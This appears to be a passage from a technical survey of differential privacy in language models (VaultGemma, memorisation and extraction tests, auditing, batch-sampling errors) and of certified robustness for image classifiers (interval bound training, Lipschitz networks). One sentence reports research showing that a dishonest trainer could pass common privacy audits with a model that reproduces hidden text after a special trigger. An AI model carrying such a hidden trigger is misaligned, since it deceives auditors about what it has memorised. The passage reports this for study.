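Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, got a different result with passages that a model is more likely to memorise. They used a public benchmark drawn from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. Each passage is 100 tokens long and occurs at least five times in the Pile. The first half is always followed by the same second half there, and the second half does not appear in the first or merely repeat itself. Of 14,460 such passages, VaultGemma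 completed 7.6% exactly, Gemma 2 2B 10.9% and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

This is compatible with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. The technical report states that repeated sequences count as separate units, so if a passage occurs in k sequences, the definition must be applied k times. Each further application multiplies the previous limit by 7.39 and adds another δ. For a passage that nobody could guess, the limit on the chance of recovery is about one in nine billion with one copy, below one in two million with five, and just under 1% with ten. With thirteen copies it exceeds 100%, so the two published numbers no longer limit the chance of recovery.

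Repetition can therefore explain the result, but five copies of each passage would not be enough. If the about 1,100 passages that VaultGemma completed had all been unguessable and had each occurred in exactly five training sequences, Diwan and colleagues would have refuted Google's claim.

More copies are likely, however, because five is the minimum count in the Pile and VaultGemma's training data is many times larger. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, though most fewer than three times. Some passages may also be predictable, since a model can sometimes complete formulaic text it has never seen. But predictability can't explain how VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-digit fingerprint of a file, when given the first half. Nobody can guess 20 random digits, so if Google's implementation is correct, the hash must have occurred in considerably more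 than five sequences.

The findings are thus compatible with the theorem, and Diwan and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Settling the matter would require knowing how many times each passage appears in Gemma's training data, but Google has not published those counts. Some of the passages may not be in the data at all.

For people whose details appear online, the unit of privacy matters more than the value of ε. A phone number on a single web page is strongly protected, but one that appears on fifty pages may have no protection. Sinha and McKenna note that a guarantee covering everything one user contributed would be better where data can be assigned to users. Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people, though this does not show that the details came from the training data.

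### Why the weights cannot settle it

Nobody can tell from VaultGemma's parameters whether it has the differential privacy guarantee, because they are only one of the many possible outputs of a randomized training algorithm.

Suppose one algorithm ignores its data and always returns the parameters W, so it is perfectly private. Another returns W if Alice's record is in the data and different parameters if it is not, so its output reveals with certainty whether Alice took part. When Alice's record is present, both algorithms release the same file. Che and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method with access only to the released model can reliably estimate how well an attacker could detect whether a record was in the training data.

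An outsider therefore has to trust Google's account of how it trained VaultGemma, unless the company supplies a cryptographic proof of the training run. Researchers who can run the training algorithm themselves can audit it. In the procedure that Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, describe, they train many models, insert a chosen record into about half of them, and try to tell from each model whether the record was there. If they identify at least 20% of the models with the record and raise false alarms on at most 1% of the others, then ε must be at least ln(20) ≈ 3, and a claim of ε = 2 is false. (In practice they work with confidence limits on both rates.)

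An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one, because a better attack might have succeeded. It also takes many training runs, which would be too expensive for a model like VaultGemma. Che and colleagues add that extracting a secret is evidence against a claim only if the secret was hard enough to guess. They also show how a dishonest trainer could pass common audits, by building models with billions of parameters that reproduce a hidden text after a special trigger, though the text goes undetected by tests based on the model's loss on it.

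### Verifying a narrower kind of privacy

Verifiers can prove weaker privacy properties of small classifiers. Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, check whether all inputs in a given region receive the same label, and whether they would still receive it if any one record had been left out of training. If so, an attacker who sees only labels in that region learns nothing about whether a particular record was used.

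Checking this directly would mean training and verifying one network for every record, plus the original. The tool Sphynx trains only 7% of these networks, uses them to predict a range for every parameter, and verifies all networks within those ranges at once. It was right in 93% of cases. Its results are not certain, because the ranges are designed to cover an unseen network with a probability of at least 0.9.

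Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, use verification to protect privacy. Their system, LUCID, computes a confidence threshold for each label. Above the threshold, leaving any single record out of the training data would not have changed the network's answer, so LUCID can return it unchanged. Below the threshold, LUCID chooses the label at random according to a privacy rule. On four datasets, including census and credit-card records, LUCID lost 1.4% accuracy with a guarantee of ε = 0, while training with differential privacy lost 12.7% on average with ε above 0.

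The two methods guarantee different things, though. LUCID protects only the records in one dataset, and only against users who see the network's labels but not its scores or parameters. It also requires the training data and retrained copies of the network, so it can't be used to check a downloaded model. Retraining a language model once for each of 13 billion sequences is infeasible.

### Shuffled batches

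A guarantee by construction holds only if the developer runs the algorithm that the proof describes. DP-SGD programs most often depart from that algorithm in how they form batches. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, which needs random access to the entire dataset and produces batches of different sizes, both of which slow training. Most programs therefore shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. The original DP-SGD paper mentioned doing this in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis", and many developers have since reported guarantees on the same basis.

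Chua and colleagues show how wrong the result can be. With σ = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffled batches. The limit on how much one record can change the probability of an outcome therefore rises from a factor of about 7 to almost 60,000. Shuffling barely improves on processing the data in a fixed order, for which ε is about 10.997.

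Under Poisson sampling, the batches are independent, and a record has about a 37% chance of entering none of them. After a shuffle, every record is in exactly one batch. An attacker who sees all the updates can then look for the one that stands out, and the updates without the record help narrow down which batch contains it.

Chua and colleagues calculated this gap for a worst case, and Annamalai and colleagues measured it by auditing shuffled training. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0, they found a leakage of at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 they measured 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. For a variant that forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order, they measured 1.00 when the claimed ε was 0.1.

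Google eventually avoided this mistake with VaultGemma. Sinha and McKenna write that the team first loaded data in uniform batches and later switched to Poisson sampling. To keep the batch size fixed, the team adapted a method from *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that fills up batches that are too small and trims those that are too large. The filler made up less than 2% of a batch.

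The problem persists elsewhere, as *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large implementations still use shuffling. Other errors are possible because sampling, clipping, noise and accounting all have to match. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library that Google used for VaultGemma, points out that training libraries usually keep these components separate. This makes private training code hard to write and check.

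### How little noise is enough

Developers would like to use less noise, but Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that there is a limit. For one pass through shuffled data in M steps, at least one of these must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

Here κ measures how far the best possible attack is from random guessing. With M = 10,000, σ must be at least 0.23. Below that, an attacker can guess whether a record was used in training, and the false positive and false negative rates are both about 27%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Spreading the training over more steps hardly helps, since even a trillion steps would only lower the threshold to 0.13. The same limit applies to Poisson sampling up to a constant factor. In the paper's experiments, noise at this level already reduced accuracy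 substantially.

VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is well above the threshold of 0.21 for 100,000 steps, so its guarantee is consistent with the theorem. The theorem helps explain why the model needed such large batches: if σ can't be much smaller, training has to average the noise over more examples. The theorem assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update, but somebody who downloads VaultGemma sees only the final parameters. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this strong assumption, not to the algorithm. A proof that assumed a weaker attacker might permit less noise.

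### Since VaultGemma

According to Google's model card, VaultGemma was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy when it came out. No larger one appears to have followed. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pre-training.

Google has meanwhile turned to private fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model to its own confidential data. Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) discussed this approach in a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. Google has already fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. The privacy guarantee covers only the company's data, so anything the model memorised in its original training stays in it. The VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

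Fine-tuning with differential privacy can also leave a model with little new knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on recent Wikipedia articles, including some about AI. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised the share of supported claims in the model's texts on AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

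## Training image classifiers with interval bounds

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee follows from its training algorithm, so nobody has to examine the finished model. Certified training, a family of methods for making classifiers robust, produces networks that are easier to verify, but a verifier still has to prove robustness for each image after training.

The usual test is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier is robust at an image x with label y if it gives the label y to every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every i. Researchers call this ℓ∞ robustness. The permitted images form a box around x, because all 3,072 values may change at once, each by up to r in either direction. Image files usually store each colour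 value as one of 256 levels, so r = 2/255 allows a change of two levels and r = 8/255 a change of eight.

### Pushing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation computes limits on a network's outputs when the input can be anywhere in the box. It describes every value by a centre c and a half-width d, starting with the image's own values and r. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how each layer changes the box:

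- A **linear layer** turns a list of values v into Wv + b, where W and b are learned parameters. The new centre is Wc + b. The new half-width is |W|d, where |W| is W without its minus signs, because in the worst case every value moves in the direction that pushes the result outwards.
- A **ReLU** turns v into max(0, v). This never falls as v rises, so the new limits are max(0, c − d) and max(0, c + d).
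- The **last layer** produces a range for every label's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is robust at this image.

The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It is sound, since the true outputs always lie within the limits, but the limits can be far too wide. For example, the toy network from the section on verification computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU's output has centre ½ and half-width ½, so the sum has centre 1 and half-width 1. The computed range is therefore [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

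The error arises because the box includes the case where both ReLUs output 1, which is impossible because one would need x = 1 and the other x = −1. A box contains only a range for each value and no information about how the values depend on each other. Writing the same function as x + 2 · max(0, −x) gives even wider bounds of [−1, 3]. The width of the bounds therefore depends on how a network computes its function, which training can change.

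### Turning the bound into a loss

A classifier's usual training loss for one image is

ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the correct label's score minus the score of the wrong label i, and the sum runs over all wrong labels. Certified training replaces each mᵢ with the lowest value that the interval bounds allow. The loss falls as the margins grow, so the new loss is never below the true loss on the worst image in the box. If it is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the sum is less than 1, every worst-case margin is positive, and the image is certified.

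Gradient descent can lower this loss by making the network classify better or by keeping the box small. One way to keep the box small is to switch units off, because a ReLU whose input is negative throughout the box outputs 0 and adds no width. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that compares certified training methods under equal conditions, finds that certified networks have fewer active units.

In an untrained network, the box can grow enormously from layer to layer. Training therefore begins with small weights and the ordinary loss, then gradually raises r from 0 to its target. For a target r of 2/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* raises r over 80 of 160 passes through the data.

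### Why looser bounds can train better

Verifiers have much tighter bounding methods than intervals, but using them in the training loss often makes the result worse. In the benchmark results that Kaulen and colleagues list for r = 8/255, plain interval training reached a certified accuracy of 35.3%, while CROWN-IBP, which bounds the network's output more tightly, reached 32.6%.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to the shape of the loss. CROWN, one of the tighter methods, bounds a ReLU from below by a straight line, which it picks according to the range of the ReLU's input x. If x ranges from −1 to slightly below 1, CROWN uses the line y = 0. If the upper limit is slightly above 1, it uses y = x, which is −1 at the left end of the range. A tiny change in the parameters can therefore make the bound jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. With intervals,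 the same change only moves the upper limit from just below 1 to just above it. In experiments on handwritten digits, CROWN produced the most jumps and intervals produced none. DeepZ, another tight method, had no jumps either, but from early in training its loss was extremely sensitive to small parameter changes.

However, the paradox depends on tuning and on the radius, and tighter bounds seem to hurt mainly when the box is large. When Kaulen and colleagues searched more thoroughly for good training settings, CROWN-IBP reached 76.8% standard and 59.9% certified accuracy at r = 2/255, compared with 71.4% and 55.5% for plain intervals. At r = 8/255, the best settings gave the tighter bound almost no weight by the end of training.

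### Mixing attacks with bounds

Adversarial training is the main alternative. It searches the box for a harmful image by repeatedly moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network on the image it finds. Since a worse image may exist, the loss on that image is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas interval bounds give an upper bound. Adversarially trained networks resist known attacks well, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about their robustness.

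Recent methods combine the two. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

λ · (interval loss) + (1 − λ) · (adversarial loss).

With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is interval training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* uses λ = 0.004 for MTL-IBP at r = 2/255 and λ = 0.5 at r = 8/255, so at the smaller radius a very small weight on the interval loss is enough to make a network verifiable. The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value no longer proves anything about an image. This does not invalidate the final certificates, which a verifier computes separately. A second method, SABR, computes interval bounds for a smaller box placed around the harmful image.

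Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to imitate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Averaged over six runs at r = 2/255, CC-Dist raised standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At r = 8/255, standard accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

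In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use the teacher's final probabilities instead of its hidden values. They train the new network to match, on an attacked image, the teacher's probabilities for the original. They prove that this amounts to adversarial training with graded labels, such as "80% cat, 15% dog", instead of just "cat". In a like-for-like comparison, this method gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than imitating hidden values, and they report the best certified results so far on several benchmarks.

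### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the strongest published results, as percentages of test images. The ordinary figure comes from *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). Kaulen and colleagues measured the results for intervals, MTL-IBP and SABR, and the remaining rows come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

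| Training | Standard, r = 2/255 | Certified, r = 2/255 | Standard, r = 8/255 | Certified, r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | over 95 | – | over 95 | – |
| Adversarial | 88.2 | 1.2 | 78.2 | 0.0 |
| Intervals only | 71.4 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 35.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| SABR | 82.0 | 64.1 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| SortNet (a Lipschitz network) | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

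The ordinary figure is for the best networks of 2021, while most of the others are for one seven-layer network, so part of the difference may be unrelated to robustness. The certified figures for adversarial training cover only the first 500 test images because verifying such networks is slow.

The adversarial network is the better baseline for measuring how much certification reduces accuracy, since it has the same architecture as CC-Dist. CC-Dist's standard accuracy is 7 points lower than the adversarial network's at r = 2/255 and 23 points lower at r = 8/255, where it misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered images. CC-Dist is also slightly less resistant to actual attacks. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, it classifies 70.7% of images correctly at the smaller radius and 36.8% at the larger, compared with 73.3% and 41.6% for the adversarial network.

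A weak verifier explains little of this loss. At r = 8/255, CC-Dist withstands AutoAttack on 36.8% of images and is certified on 35.5%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.3 percentage points. At r = 2/255, it could add about 6 points. On the remaining images, the network either misclassifies the unperturbed image or has a known counterexample.

Larger tasks remain difficult even at r = 1/255. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, CC-Dist classifies 28.2% correctly and has certificates for 14.0%.

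### Tuning and progress

Comparisons between these methods are less reliable than their reported precision implies. *CTBENCH* found that earlier papers had tuned their training settings so poorly that almost every method beat its own published results in a fair test, and much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappeared. It also found that different certified models make many of the same mistakes.

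Kaulen and colleagues object that even this benchmark reports a single setting per method, although there is a trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. A method may look worse on one measure only because it was tuned for the other. They ran 300 automated tuning trials per method at each radius and kept every setting that no other setting beat on both measures. SABR did best where standard accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy does. Tuning alone raised SABR at r = 2/255 from its original 79.2% standard and 62.8% certified accuracy to 82.0% and 64.1%, about the level that CC-Dist reaches with a teacher.

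Certified accuracy at r = 8/255 has improved very little. Plain interval training certified 35.0% of images in 2021, and CC-Dist certifies 35.5% in 2026. Standard accuracy rose more over the same period, from 48.9% to 55.1%, but better tuning of plain interval training accounts for more than half of this gain.

Researchers in this field also commonly tune their methods on the test images, which makes results too optimistic. The table's figures for intervals, MTL-IBP, SABR and CC-Dist all have this flaw. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held back a fifth of the training images for tuning, every method did worse at r = 2/255, and nearly all settings did worse at r = 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop.

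### One certificate per image

None of these training methods guarantees that the network is robust at any particular image. For each test image, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* first tries quick bounds and an attack. If neither determines whether the network is robust at that image, it runs a branch-and-bound verifier for up to ten minutes. At r = 2/255, training CC-Dist takes about four and a half hours, and verifying it on the 10,000 test images takes an estimated 30 hours.

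The verifier's effect on certified accuracy depends on the radius. When MTL-IBP first appeared, quick bounds certified 51.4% of test images at r = 2/255, and branch and bound raised this to 63.2%. At r = 8/255, branch and bound added less than one percentage point. Much of the certification depends on branch and bound when the network is trained with a small λ, while a large λ makes quick bounds sufficient but greatly reduces accuracy.

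Certified training therefore combines the two approaches. Its certificates are as sound as those for any other network, but a verifier must compute one for each image, including images that arrive once the classifier is in use. A new image comes without a correct label, so the verifier can prove only that the classifier gives every image in the box the same answer, which may be wrong.

Long verification times make the method hard to use, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify. They found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their comparisons on CIFAR-10 unchanged. For SABR at r = 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

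### What intervals cannot bound exactly

Training can change how a network computes a function, but it can't make the interval bounds exact for every function. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape computes |x| with exact interval bounds on every input range. The same holds for any function that falls and then rises, or rises and then falls.

When three points on a line have alternating labels, a classifier's output must rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Suppose the points are at −2, 0 and 2, and the specification requires each point's label to hold up to halfway to its neighbour. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer can meet this specification. But Mirman and colleagues show that, for every network that classifies the points correctly, interval analysis fails to prove some part of it.

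They also prove that if points with alternating labels are 2 apart on a line, no network with one hidden layer has interval certificates at radius r for 2/r + 5 or more of them (rounding 2/r up). At r = 0.5, nine points are too many. Such a network is a sum of ramps, some sloping up and others down, and many of them continue far past where they are needed. Opposite slopes cancel in the true function, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes, so the bounds widen with each additional point until they include both positive and negative scores.

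### Tighter relaxations

Baader and colleagues worked out which functions can be bounded exactly with tighter methods. For functions of one variable, interval bounds can be exact if the function only rises or only falls. The triangle relaxation, the tightest that treats each ReLU separately, can also be exact for convex functions such as |x|. For a ReLU input v between −1 and 1, it adds the upper bound max(0, v) ≤ (v + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs of the toy network gives an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which is the true maximum.

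With two variables, the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds even for the larger of two numbers. A network can compute max(x, y) as y + max(0, x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the relaxation's upper bound is y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Adding layers doesn't help. In any ReLU network that computes this function, there is a point on the line x = y near which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that the network can be collapsed there into the simple one above without loosening its bounds, so it can't give exact bounds either. Yet the exact range is easy to find by hand, because max(x, y) never falls as x or y rises, so it is enough to check the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

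A multi-neuron relaxation, which constrains several values together, solves this case. It can include the constraint max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which implies y + max(0, x − y) ≤ 1. Repeating the step gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs.

Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations are still incomplete on general networks. The error can be arbitrarily large, because scaling up the output weights scales up the error too. Even a relaxation that treats 99% of a network's layers together is incomplete, because inserting layers that only copy their input can push the two parts that matter too far apart for the relaxation to cover both at once.

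Rewriting the network makes the relaxation complete, but the proof does not provide a usable method. It adds units to the end of the network that cut off its output at the true minimum and maximum. These units never change the output, but they make the relaxation's bounds exact. Building them requires already knowing the minimum and maximum, which the verifier was supposed to find. The theorem is valuable as a result about expressiveness because it shows that every function a ReLU network can compute can be computed by some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest training with such relaxations, though they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

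### How much of the gap the theorems explain

Mirman and colleagues claim more than their theorem shows when they present it as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The regions around their three points touch, which leaves no room for error in the interval bounds. With r = 0.9 instead of 1, the regions are separated, so a continuous function can equal 1, −1 and 1 on them. By the result of Wang and colleagues from the opening section, some network approximates this function with interval bounds that are off by less than 0.5. These bounds have the right sign on all three regions, so interval analysis proves that the network classifies them correctly.

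The same argument applies to photographs if images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, as *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found for common image datasets. In that case, these theorems don't rule out a network with an interval certificate for every CIFAR-10 image, though it might have to be impossibly large. The theorems also don't show how accurate a seven-layer network can be. The limit for networks with one hidden layer holds even when there are gaps between the regions, but it does not apply to deeper networks.

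The theorems show that a network can't have exact interval bounds everywhere, and that a tighter relaxation would leave more functions to choose from, but they don't establish how much of the gap these limits explain. The experiments suggest that much of the difficulty is in training, because better settings alone recovered several points of accuracy, and bounds that allow more functions can still produce worse networks.

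Certified accuracy at r = 8/255 also depends on the type of network. The four certified training methods for ReLU networks in the table all reach about 35%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may face a fundamental limit at this radius, though nobody has proved one. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its scores can change, reaches 40.4%, so the method, not the task, accounts for nearly five points of the gap.

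## Limiting how fast a classifier's output can change

SortNet, which did better than the interval-trained networks at r = 8/255, belongs to a family of classifiers whose scores can change only slowly as the input changes. A function is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs, the distance between the outputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. If a developer knows L, they can certify a classifier's answer from its scores, without running a verifier.

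SortNet's radius limits the change to each colour value separately. Most work on Lipschitz networks uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and from here on r is the limit on that distance. With colour values between 0 and 1, r = 1 allows one value to change by all 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

### From a lead to a radius

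Suppose the top score leads the second by m, and the network's list of scores is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it moves at most s when the input moves a distance s. The lead shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the second rises by the same amount t. This moves the list by √(t² + t²) = t√2 and reduces the lead by 2t. A move of s can therefore reduce the lead by at most s√2, so the label cannot change while s is below m/√2.

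Suppose a classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 gives its top two classes scores of 2.0 and 1.2. The lead is 0.8, so the prediction cannot change within a radius of 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57 of the input. In the worst case, the two scores tie at 1.6 at exactly that distance. For a network with Lipschitz constant L and a lead of m, the radius is m/(L√2).

A large lead guarantees little if the Lipschitz constant is unknown. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), ResNet-56, an ordinary network, gives the right label of a CIFAR-10 image a lead of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 in the worst direction removes that lead. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a lead of only 0.34 on the same image certifies a radius of 0.24.

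Ordinary networks usually have a finite Lipschitz constant too, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but it is often far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100 and every certificate is 100 times too small.

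Designers avoid this problem with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A layer that uses one stretches no direction more than another, so the next layer has no uneven stretching to cancel, and the product of the layers' constants is exactly 1.

### Training without leaving the orthogonal matrices

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each matrix, which leaves it no longer orthogonal. Early Lipschitz networks were trained with a penalty in the loss that kept the matrices close to orthogonal but gave no strict bound. Most later ones learn an unconstrained matrix θ and compute an orthogonal one from it, for example exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the exponential function for matrices and θᵀ is θ with rows and columns swapped. The computed matrix is orthogonal for every θ, but the conversion has to run for every layer at every training step.

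Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, changed the training step itself. Their optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. What remains describes a small rotation A, and the optimiser multiplies the old matrix by exp(A), so the result is again orthogonal. The full formula is

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Large models train with very small steps, so the first few terms are enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, stopping after A²/2 stretches distances by about one part in ten million. These errors add up, so once per pass through the data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

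An image classifier must also combine information from neighbouring pixels. Most use convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues argue that a convolution on a single channel, with the edges of the image wrapped around, preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is nonzero and equals 1 or −1. Such a convolution merely shifts the picture. (Their theorem is slightly too general. On an image three pixels wide, the weights ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ also preserve distances. It does hold when the convolution covers at most half the image in each direction, which is the usual case.)

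LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. Each block rotates the values at every position, moves a quarter of the channels one step up, down, left or right, and rotates back. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which never moves two values further apart. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

LipNeXt has no attention, the operation at the core of transformers. Attention multiplies the input by itself, and such products have no Lipschitz constant. The slope of x², for example, is 2x, which grows without limit. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

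LipNeXt uses only simple operations, so it can train in fast 16-bit arithmetic. This arithmetic occasionally caused numerical overflow in LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, one pass through ImageNet takes 17.8 minutes for a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million.

The certificates depend on the matrices being orthogonal. If rounding errors let each of 32 blocks stretch distances by 1%, the whole network could stretch them by 37%, and the true radii would be 27% smaller than the certified ones. Some programs estimate a layer's constant by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimated constant is too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a model that a flawed certifier rated robust on 98.42% of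 handwritten digits at r = 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

### Accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for a small and a large radius. The figures are percentages of test images from all 1,000 classes:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Standard, r = 36/255 | Certified, r = 36/255 | Standard, r = 1 | Certified, r = 1 |
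|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At r = 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight points above LiResNet's. At the smaller radius, it is 3.6 points above BRONet's, but the gap is only half a point when BRONet also trains on AI-generated images, even though LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters. A ResNet-50, a standard classifier with about 25 million parameters and no certificates, labels about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. LipNeXt's standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower, even at the smaller radius.

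The paper's experiments on model size use a random selection of 400 ImageNet classes, an easier task than the 1,000 classes in the main results. The one-billion-parameter model has a certified accuracy of 30.0% at r = 1 on the 400 classes, compared with 21.1% on all 1,000. On the smaller set, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers.

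CIFAR-10 results are much closer to those of ordinary networks:

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Standard | Certified, r = 36/255 | Certified, r = 72/255 | Certified, r = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
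| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Cayley | 68 million | yes | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The best LipNeXt model labels 92.7% of images correctly, slightly below the 95% or more that ordinary networks achieve. Its certificates and those of the interval-trained networks cover different sets of image changes, so the certified percentages are not comparable. In a box that allows each colour value to change by up to 2/255, the corners are at a Euclidean distance of 111/255 from the original image, just beyond the largest radius in the table.

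Training data made more difference than the choice of layer. Generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9% at r = 108/255. A larger network built from the 2021 Cayley layers and trained with the same kind of data comes within a point of that. Without the extra data, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, a sign of overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. Closing the remaining gap this way would take a lot of data, but the measurement suggests that much of the gap comes from learning rather than from the constraint.

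### ReLUs and sorting

The constraint rules out many functions if the network uses ReLUs, as *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) explains. No layer of a 1-Lipschitz network can steepen the function, so every layer must preserve the full slope for the output to have slope 1. A ReLU preserves it for positive inputs but outputs a constant 0 for negative ones.

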